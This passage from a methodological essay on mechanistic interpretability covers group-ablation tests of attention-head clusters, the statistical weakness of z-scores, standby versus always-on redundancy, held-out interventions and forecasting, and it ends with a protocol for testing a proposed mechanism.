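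The synthetic Pythia cluster is much less distinct. Its 25 heads are spread over seven layers and have several labels. Ablating them did 72% as much damage as ablating all 56 heads in those layers, and accuracy fell by an amount well within the range for ablating the random groups. Xu calls this a weak pass and says the cluster is too diffuse to count as a circuit. The cluster also has more heads than the 4 to 12 that the paper sets for Pythia.

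### A real cluster that fails in OLMoE

In OLMoE, clustering all the natural-text examples together gave groups that matched the labels no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.006 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings). Xu suspected that the router's choice of experts affects which heads are active together, so he divided the examples into four subsets by their routing and fitted an Ising model to each. In one subset of 637 examples, the index rose to 0.191.

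Smaller samples can produce higher values by chance, so he repeated the analysis with ten random divisions into four subsets. The highest value in each division averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so the agreement with the labels is unlikely to be due to chance. But this result concerns the clustering as a whole, and only 2 of the 22 heads in the cluster he later ablated had a label.

Ablating the 22 heads lowered the loss both inside and outside the subset, and by more than ablating random groups of heads did. Ablating a circuit that works only with a particular kind of routing should raise the loss inside the subset and have little effect outside it. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add harmful noise, which is close to the third reading.

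The other metrics make this less certain. On the subset where the cluster was found, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, about as much as with random groups, and the target logit fell by 1.52. The paper describes the logit as moving in the wrong direction, but by its own criteria a lower target logit is damage. A lower loss without higher accuracy may only mean that the model became less confident in its wrong answers. If the right token's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, the loss falls by 2.3 nats, but the model may still choose the wrong token. Outside the subset, the target logit also rose slightly, by 0.24, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points, so the evidence that the heads do harm is stronger there.

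The test shows that statistical evidence for a clustering doesn't guarantee that ablating one of its clusters will damage the output. It is much weaker evidence that dense and mixture-of-experts models differ, because Xu tested only one mixture-of-experts model and acknowledges that its cluster was larger, more scattered and less isolated than the best ones in OLMo.

### Attention patterns and damage during training

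Xu also tested whether a head's attention pattern appears at the same time as its importance. He took the heads that had a given label at the end of training and ablated them in copies of the models saved earlier in training.

After 2 billion training tokens, the OLMo heads that would later attend to the first token gave it only 0.6 times the uniform baseline attention. Yet ablating them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random groups. In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads already attended to the previous token at 74 times the baseline, but ablating them lowered the loss and had no clear effect on accuracy. In OLMoE, the first-token heads' preference rose from 30 to 187 times the baseline between 419 and 838 billion tokens, but ablating them changed accuracy by about the same amount at both points.

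He also tested the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions a head's output spans across inputs. A high ratio suggests the output depends on the content of the text. The previous-token heads in Pythia had a high ratio of 32 at the point where ablating them did no damage, so this measure could not identify important heads either.

Xu describes the OLMo result as function appearing before form, but the ablation shows only that the heads already had some effect, not that they already performed the function they have at the end of training. The evidence also depends on the metric. The effect on loss in the early OLMo copy was only 0.4 standard deviations above the average for random groups, and in three of the later OLMoE copies it was slightly below that average.

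### How far to trust the comparison

The study's results are z-scores. A z-score is the cluster's effect minus the average effect of the random groups, divided by the standard deviation of the random groups' effects. For OLMo on natural text, the z-score is 36 for loss and about −50 for both accuracy and target logit. For Pythia, the z-score for target logit is −52.5.

These z-scores are much less precise than they look, because each standard deviation is estimated from only five values. If the effects of random groups follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a z-score of 36 could be anything from about 13 to 61. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the size of the score means little. Xu attributes it partly to the unusually small spread of the random groups, and notes that the same model's synthetic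 cluster raised the loss by more but had a z-score of only 1.83.

The uncertainty matters most for low scores like 1.83. If the standard deviation were known, a z-score at least that high would occur by chance about 3% of the time. When it is estimated from five controls, the chance rises to about 8.5%. Ranking the cluster against the five controls gives even weaker evidence, because a cluster no different from those random groups has a one in six chance of doing the most damage.

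Xu's earlier work shows how much the effect of ablating random groups of heads can vary. Without ablation, Pythia 1B was right on 4.05% of synthetic induction examples. Across ablations of nine random groups, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, and he could not find a consistent reason for the large improvement. He recommends using at least five random groups when effects are large or have an unexpected sign. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also averages over five random selections, while *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* zeroes 1,024 random sets of eight heads and every subset of the five-head groups it selects.

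The layers that the random heads come from may matter more than the number of random groups. In the synthetic tests, Xu took the random heads from the same layers as the cluster. Xu reports no such restriction for the natural-text tests, and the general procedure is to draw from all heads outside the cluster. Of the 246 other heads in OLMo, only 22 are in layers 0 and 1, so a random group of ten would contain about one head from those layers, and the test would mostly compare early heads with late ones. Some of the study's strongest results may therefore reflect the importance of early layers rather than of these particular clusters.

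### Whether the clustering helped

Even with perfect controls, passing the test would not show that co-activation was useful for finding the heads, because the labels also influenced which heads were chosen. Xu found the same five heads in OLMo without clustering, by ranking all heads by how strongly they attend to the current token. It would be better to compare the cluster with groups chosen from the labels alone. Xu also based the acceptable size range on those five heads, so the range depended partly on one of the results.

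The clusters changed considerably with the inputs. For the same model, the adjusted Rand index between the clusterings from synthetic inputs and from natural text was at most 0.15. In the dense models, mutual information, a simpler measure of association between two heads, matched the labels about twice as well as the Ising couplings did. Xu did not ablate the resulting clusters, so whether ablating them would do more damage is unknown.

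A pass also doesn't show that the heads work together. Ablating ten heads that are each important for a different reason would do more damage than ablating ten random heads. To rule this out, researchers can compare the damage from ablating the heads together with the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone, as in the secret code example. This comparison isn't possible for the five tests because they include no ablations of single heads. Researchers can also compare the cluster with random groups whose heads do as much damage when ablated individually.

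### Zeroed outputs and compensation

Zeroing a cluster can exaggerate its importance by removing a constant signal that later layers rely on, as happened with the capital-city neurons Yavuz studied.

The OLMo cluster on natural text could have a similar problem. Many of its heads mainly attend to the first token or the current one, and a head that copies from the same first token writes nearly the same output each time. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages, or with their values on other texts, would show how much of the 1.44-nat increase remains. Xu did not try this, and notes that the difference between the dense models and OLMoE could reverse with a gentler method.

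Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In the IOI circuit, backup heads take over when the three name movers are ablated, so a group-ablation test could easily have rejected the name movers. When a cluster fails the test, researchers can look for heads whose effect grows after the cluster is ablated, then ablate both together. A large positive interaction between the two groups would suggest that those heads are a backup.

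## Testing whether the proposed mechanism is right

Passing the group-ablation test shows that the output depends on a cluster, but the account of how the cluster works can still be false. *Structure is not mechanism* has an example from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. The researchers ablated rows of weights in one MLP layer, each of which adds to one number in the residual stream. Ablating row 161 raised the loss by 287% and ablating row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but ablating both raised it by only 2.1%. A second implementation gave the same damage, so the effect was real. The researchers rejected the simplest explanation, in which the rows point in opposite directions and cancel each other out, so that losing row 161 leaves row 749 unopposed. They rejected it because the two rows were the most similar of the 19,900 pairs among the layer's 200 largest rows, and they proposed no other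 explanation.

The ablations used to find a cluster cannot also confirm its proposed mechanism, partly because the cluster was selected for its large measured interactions. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads. If no pair interacted and every measurement contained only independent random error, the largest measured interaction would still be almost four standard deviations above zero. Measuring that pair again on new prompts would give about zero on average.

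The researchers chose their account because it fits the ablations they ran. Rival accounts may fit those ablations equally well and predict the same results on any number of new prompts, so testing on new prompts may not rule them out. Sometimes the ablations do not even determine which units are involved. If a researcher ablates unit C exactly when A and B are both off, extra damage in those runs could come from C or from an interaction between A and B.

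Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, deliberately created a similar problem in an artificial system. An irrelevant unit was ablated in exactly the same experiments as a relevant one, so either could explain the results. New combinations that ablated one unit without the other showed which was irrelevant. These were held-out interventions, meaning that their results are not used to find the cluster or form the hypothesis. To test a mechanism, researchers need held-out interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results.

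### Two kinds of redundant pair

Suppose that losing A or B alone costs nothing and losing both costs 4 points. The interaction is +4, which indicates redundancy, but at least two mechanisms would produce it. Let a and b be the outputs of the two units, and let the score be a + b, up to a maximum of 4. In an always-on pair, both units output 4 regardless of each other. In a standby pair, A outputs 4 and B supplies only what is missing:

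b = 4 − a

| Intervention | B's output, always on | B's output, standby | Score, always on | Score, standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A, hold B at its intact value | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both mechanisms give identical scores in the four runs that determine the interaction. B's output distinguishes them. Ablating A raises that output from 0 to 4 in the standby pair and leaves it at 4 in the always-on pair. The last row shows a second test that uses only the score. If A is ablated and B cannot respond, the score falls to 0 in the standby pair but stays at 4 in the always-on pair.

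In a language model, ablating unit A can also raise unit B's output even if B is not a standby for A. Each layer normalises the residual stream, so ablating any unit with a large output scales up the other contributions that later layers receive. Researchers can check for this by ablating an unrelated unit with an output of similar size. If B is a standby for A, its output should rise much less than it does when A is ablated.

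The order of the layers can rule out a standby mechanism before any experiment. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none can respond to the loss of another. In the IOI circuit, the three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Two of the eight backup name movers, 9.0 and 9.7, are also in layer 9, so ablating the name movers cannot change their outputs. If these two backups matter more after the ablation, the cause must be how later layers use their outputs.

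### Silencing one half of the motor cortex, or both

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) faced a similar choice between mechanisms in the mouse experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*. They used light to briefly silence one or both halves of a motor area whose activity holds the plan while a mouse waits to move. Models can sustain such activity with positive feedback, but this feedback can also make them sensitive to disturbances.

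Hu and colleagues describe three possible accounts. Each half may sustain the activity by itself, the two halves may hold it redundantly, or each may depend on the other. These accounts lead to different predictions, as does a fourth possibility, that another brain region keeps a copy of the plan:

| Account | After silencing one half | After silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Each half relies only on itself | The silenced half does not recover | Neither recovers |
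| Each half needs the other | Both lose the plan | Neither recovers |
| Either half can hold the plan and restore the other | The silenced half recovers | Neither recovers |
| Another region keeps a copy | The silenced half recovers | Both recover |

Activity recovered after one half was silenced, but when both were silenced it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Only the third account predicts both results. Silencing one half would not, on its own, have ruled out a copy elsewhere, and silencing both would not have distinguished the first three accounts. Measuring only the mouse's behaviour might not have been enough either, because the mouse could still make the right movement if one half held the plan and the other never recovered.

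These two experiments rule out only a copy of the plan that survives without the motor area. The motor area and another region could still sustain the plan together in a loop. Later work suggests that the other region may be the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing certain cerebellar regions abolished the signal there that distinguished the planned movements, and that the signal did not return. But *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* found that activity in the motor area recovered quickly even after both sides of the cerebellum were disturbed, and suggests that other regions may help to restore it. So the account of how the two halves restore each other could be right and still not fully explain how the brain holds the plan.

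### Neurons that start a transition

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed hypothesis, in which each group of neurons has a specific role. A hidden Markov model switches at random between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest one they used has two states, switches between them with 5% probability at each step, and emits the current state's own symbol 99% of the time. They trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics. The network they studied most closely has 150 neurons and receives 100 random numbers at every step.

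Without noise, the network's activity settles at a single point. With noise, it circles between two regions, one for each symbol, lingering in each before moving quickly to the other. Torre and colleagues found six neurons, in two groups of three, that become active at the start of these transitions. While the network lingers in a region, the input to these "kick neurons" is well below their activation threshold. It approaches the threshold at the edge of the region and exceeds it during the transition.

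The weights show that two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, each excite one group of kick neurons and inhibit the other. This suggested the hypothesis that a population accumulates noise until it activates its kick neurons, which then push the network into the other region.

To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers multiplied either the kick neurons' activity or the noise drive from the corresponding population by 0 or 2. They compared each altered run with a normal 60-step run with the same starting point and noise. Removing either the activity or the noise drive trapped the network in its current region. Doubling either one made the network overshoot the other region, much as it would with stronger noise. When the researchers instead manipulated control neurons outside the two populations, the kick neurons still received their noise drive and the network still switched.

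Torre and colleagues had identified the neurons from their activity and weights, so these interventions were held-out tests. The overshoot from strengthening the neurons is particularly useful evidence because general disruption of the network would not explain it, whereas ablating almost any important neurons might stop the transitions through such disruption. Removing the noise drive is less informative by itself, because this network stops switching without noise whatever the mechanism. But removing the drive from particular populations is enough to stop the switching, while manipulating the control neurons has no such effect, and this difference is informative.

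It is still unclear whether the populations act only through the kick neurons or also influence the transition by another route. Researchers could test this by removing the noise drive and replaying the kick neurons' normal activity. If the populations have no other necessary role, the network should switch again. The main test also used only one network, trained on the two-state model, although Torre and colleagues describe the same pattern of slow regions and fast transitions in networks trained on more complex models.

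### Predicting where a unit acts and what it holds

A hypothesis can also specify where in the input a unit matters. *Structure is not mechanism* tests this for one row of weights in GENERator, a model that generates DNA sequences. Ablating the row raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. The row was most active at the first position of the sequence, and ablating its contribution only there raised the loss to 8.722. Ablating it everywhere else left the loss at 6.386. When the researchers ablated the row completely and then restored its contribution at the first position, the loss returned to 6.386. Restoring it at a different position instead left the loss at 8.754. Almost all the damage therefore comes from losing the row's contribution at the first position. That position also receives an unusual amount of attention, but the researchers did not manipulate attention, so they do not claim that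 the row causes this.

Predictions of exact values provide an even stricter test. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a general form for such predictions, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm and matches each of its variables to particular units. An "interchange intervention" sets those units to the values they have on another input, and the researcher makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should still match the algorithm's. The share of interventions on which the outputs match measures how good an approximate hypothesis is.

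In the proposed mechanism for ARC's network that finds the second-largest number, neurons 2 and 4 together hold the largest number so far, and neuron 7 holds that maximum minus the latest number. A rival account might be that the pair holds only the previous number. On the inputs 3, 1, 5 and 4, both accounts predict the same values for neuron 7, which ends at 5 − 4 = 1. To distinguish them, we can run the network on another sequence that begins 7, 2, and copy the values of neurons 2 and 4 after the 2 into the original run, just before the 5 arrives. If the proposed mechanism is right, the pair now holds 7 as the largest number so far, so neuron 7 should end at 7 − 4 = 3, whereas the rival account still predicts 1.

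Researchers can also replace part of a network with what they think it computes. Erramilli did this in small transformers compiled from known programs, two of which detect an A followed by a B. In one of them, ablating the detector lowered the output's R² (the share of variation explained) from 1.00 to about −0.05, slightly worse than always guessing the average. Erramilli then rebuilt the detector's activations from two earlier variables, whether the previous letter was A and whether the current one was B. Only adding their effects restored R² to about 0.55, while also including their product restored it to 1.00, as expected if the detector requires both letters.

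The same programs show that an interaction can depend on the choice of units. An additive model predicts the result perfectly if the units include the detector itself, but needs an interaction term if they include only the detector's two inputs. An interaction in a trained network may likewise arise because the researcher measured the inputs to a detector but not the detector itself.

### Forecasting unseen ablations

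Researchers who do not know enough to propose exact values can still test their account of which units depend on which. They fit a model to the results of some ablations and use it to predict the results of others. If including an interaction term improves these predictions, the term describes an interaction that extends beyond the ablations they used to fit the model.

Erramilli applied this test to three groups of heads in the IOI circuit: the 3 name movers, the 8 backups and the 2 negative name movers, which make the right name less likely. The experiment ablated 239 different subsets of these heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and it tested predictions only on subsets not used in fitting. The baseline model let each group's effect depend in any way on how many of its heads were ablated, but assumed that the effects of the three groups were additive. Erramilli then added one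 interaction between groups at a time.

| Interaction term added | Interaction when whole groups are ablated | Average forecast error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name movers | about 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.754 |

The interactions in the second column come from separate experiments with eight kinds of prompt. On one of these, ablating the name movers and backups together lowered the preference for the right name by 1.869, although the separate losses add up to only 0.813. Accounting for this dependence barely improved the forecasts. The most useful term was the interaction between the name movers and negative name movers, even though ablating both groups together only slightly improved the score. Removing the negative name movers raised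 the score by 2.27 when the name movers were intact but by only 0.44 when they were missing, so a model that ignores this interaction will often be wrong.

A large joint effect is a poor guide to predictive value, although in this case the ranking of the interactions matched the ranking of the forecasts. Erramilli attributes the weak result with backups to compensation being strongest when both whole groups are missing, which few of the tested subsets come close to. If each head were independently missing half the time, all eight backups would be missing in 1 run out of 256, but both negative name movers in 1 out of 4. Erramilli balanced the sample to reduce such differences, but the value of a term still depends on which ablations the researcher wants to predict.

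The forecasts used only one prompt template, so they are evidence about new combinations of heads but not about new kinds of prompts. They also can't distinguish a standby pair from an always-on pair. Both pairs have the same scores under every combination of ordinary ablations, so any model fitted to those scores would forecast equally well for both.

The same procedure can favour a model without interactions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli shifted activations along eight directions related to harmful requests and measured how this changed the model's tendency to refuse. The test used new combinations of shifts, at a new strength, on new prompts. An additive model explained 98.3% of the variation, and adding interaction terms for all 28 pairs of directions changed the average error by less than 1%. Interactions may still exist, since the data are compatible with an improvement of up to about 6%,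 but there was no evidence that including them improved the forecasts.

*Structure is not mechanism* uses the method to study ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, including the two whose interaction was +2.01 under full ablation but +0.05 under partial suppression. Fully ablating one of these two rows raised the loss by 0.02 and ablating the other raised it by 0.01, but ablating both raised it by 2.04. The researchers fitted models to many combinations of the ten rows and tested them on 20 held-out combinations at each strength. Adding the 45 pair interactions to an additive model raised R² from 0.58 to 0.79 under full ablation and from 0.52 to 0.89 under partial suppression. The pair terms also reduced the average error in all 100 alternative splits of the data.

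In the fitted model, the same two rows had the largest of the 45 interactions at both intervention strengths, although the size of that interaction differed greatly. This agreement is reassuring, but the held-out forecasts test all the pair terms together, so they do not confirm this pair separately. They also do not explain why the network still works when either row is removed but not when both are.

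A forecast can be poor even when the proposed pairs are right. Erramilli tested the method on an artificial system of 64 units in which the interacting pairs were known. With moderate noise, the method still identified the right pairs, but its forecasts were poor because its estimates of how strongly the units interacted were too inaccurate.

### One wiring diagram, fifty trained networks

A mechanism that passes these tests may still depend on the exact intervention or the particular network. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied both problems in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows the anatomy of the fly brain, with 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection. Training set the remaining 734 parameters so that the network could estimate motion in films. The developers released 50 trained networks with the same wiring.

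In real flies, T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of motion. Dhawan silenced the output of all T4 and T5 cells in each of 50 networks, then tested each network on eight clips of moving stripes. Forty networks kept their normal response on at most two clips, eight on three or four, and two on six. Someone studying only one network could therefore have concluded either that these cells are essential or that the network largely works without them, depending on which one they studied.

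Even the 40 clear cases have two possible explanations. A separate decoder estimates motion from the activity of 34 cell types, eight of which are T4 and T5 types. Silencing these eight may have disrupted the rest of the network or merely deprived the decoder of part of its input. Blocking only their connections to other cells, while keeping their input to the decoder, would help distinguish these explanations. If the rest of the network depends on T4 and T5, the response should still break down.

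In ten of the networks, Dhawan also ablated all 604 connections one at a time by three methods, replacing each connection's signal with zero, its average signal during other films, or its signal during a different stimulus. For each method, Dhawan listed the 20 connections with the largest effects. On average, only 6.6 connections appeared on all three lists for one behaviour, and 5.3 for another.

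Averages used for ablation should come from inputs other than those in the test. When Dhawan replaced signals with their averages during the same film, a search found circuits that seemed to reproduce the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But only 3 of the 16 contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder. The other 13 succeeded because the averages themselves carried information about the film. When Dhawan used zeros instead, the same search found no adequate circuit of up to 60 connections in any of the ten networks.

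Predictions also have to be designed for the intervention used to test them. Dhawan used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, and compared these estimates with the effects measured by replacing signals with averages from other films. Estimates designed for setting signals to zero had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for estimates designed for replacing signals with those averages. Both sets of estimates ranked the most important connections highly, so a researcher who checked only the top of the list could have missed the problem.

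Another experiment avoided the decoder by measuring the T4 and T5 cells directly. Dhawan looked for small sets of cell types sufficient to preserve these cells' preference for particular directions, and found them in 25 of the 50 networks. A cell type called Mi1 was in all 25 sets, but many of the other members varied. Dhawan detected no link between a network's accuracy and whether the search succeeded, so poor training does not obviously explain the failures.

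The standard for success was also lenient, because the cells could respond far too strongly or too weakly and still pass. Dhawan later checked six successful sets, requiring responses between half and twice their normal size, and only two still passed.

### A protocol for testing a mechanism

The following steps use the hypothesis that head B is a standby for head A in a language model.

1. **Fix the hypothesis.** Before any new intervention, write down the heads, their roles, the kinds of prompt and the metric, along with a result that would refute the hypothesis. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly networks would respond to a certain stationary pattern as real flies do. Only three did for each of two versions of the pattern, and none did for both, so the prediction clearly failed.
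2. **List rivals and contrasting predictions.** B may be always on, or its output may rise only because the residual stream has become smaller. Choose interventions on which these accounts disagree, such as ablating A while holding B at its intact value. Randomly chosen ablations may mostly test cases where all the accounts agree.
3. **Hold out interventions and prompts.** Find the heads using one set and test the hypothesis on another. If a failed test leads to a revised hypothesis, that test has become part of the evidence behind the revision, and the new version needs new tests.
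4. **Vary the ablation method.** Try zeros, averages from other prompts and values from individual prompts, and work out what the hypothesis predicts for each. If A's output hardly varies, replacing it with its average barely changes what B receives. B should then respond to zeroing A but not to the average.
5. **Repeat the test on networks trained from other random seeds.** The same role may belong to differently numbered heads, so identify them again by the original procedure instead of copying their positions. Report how many networks pass. If only one trained network is available, limit the claim to that network.
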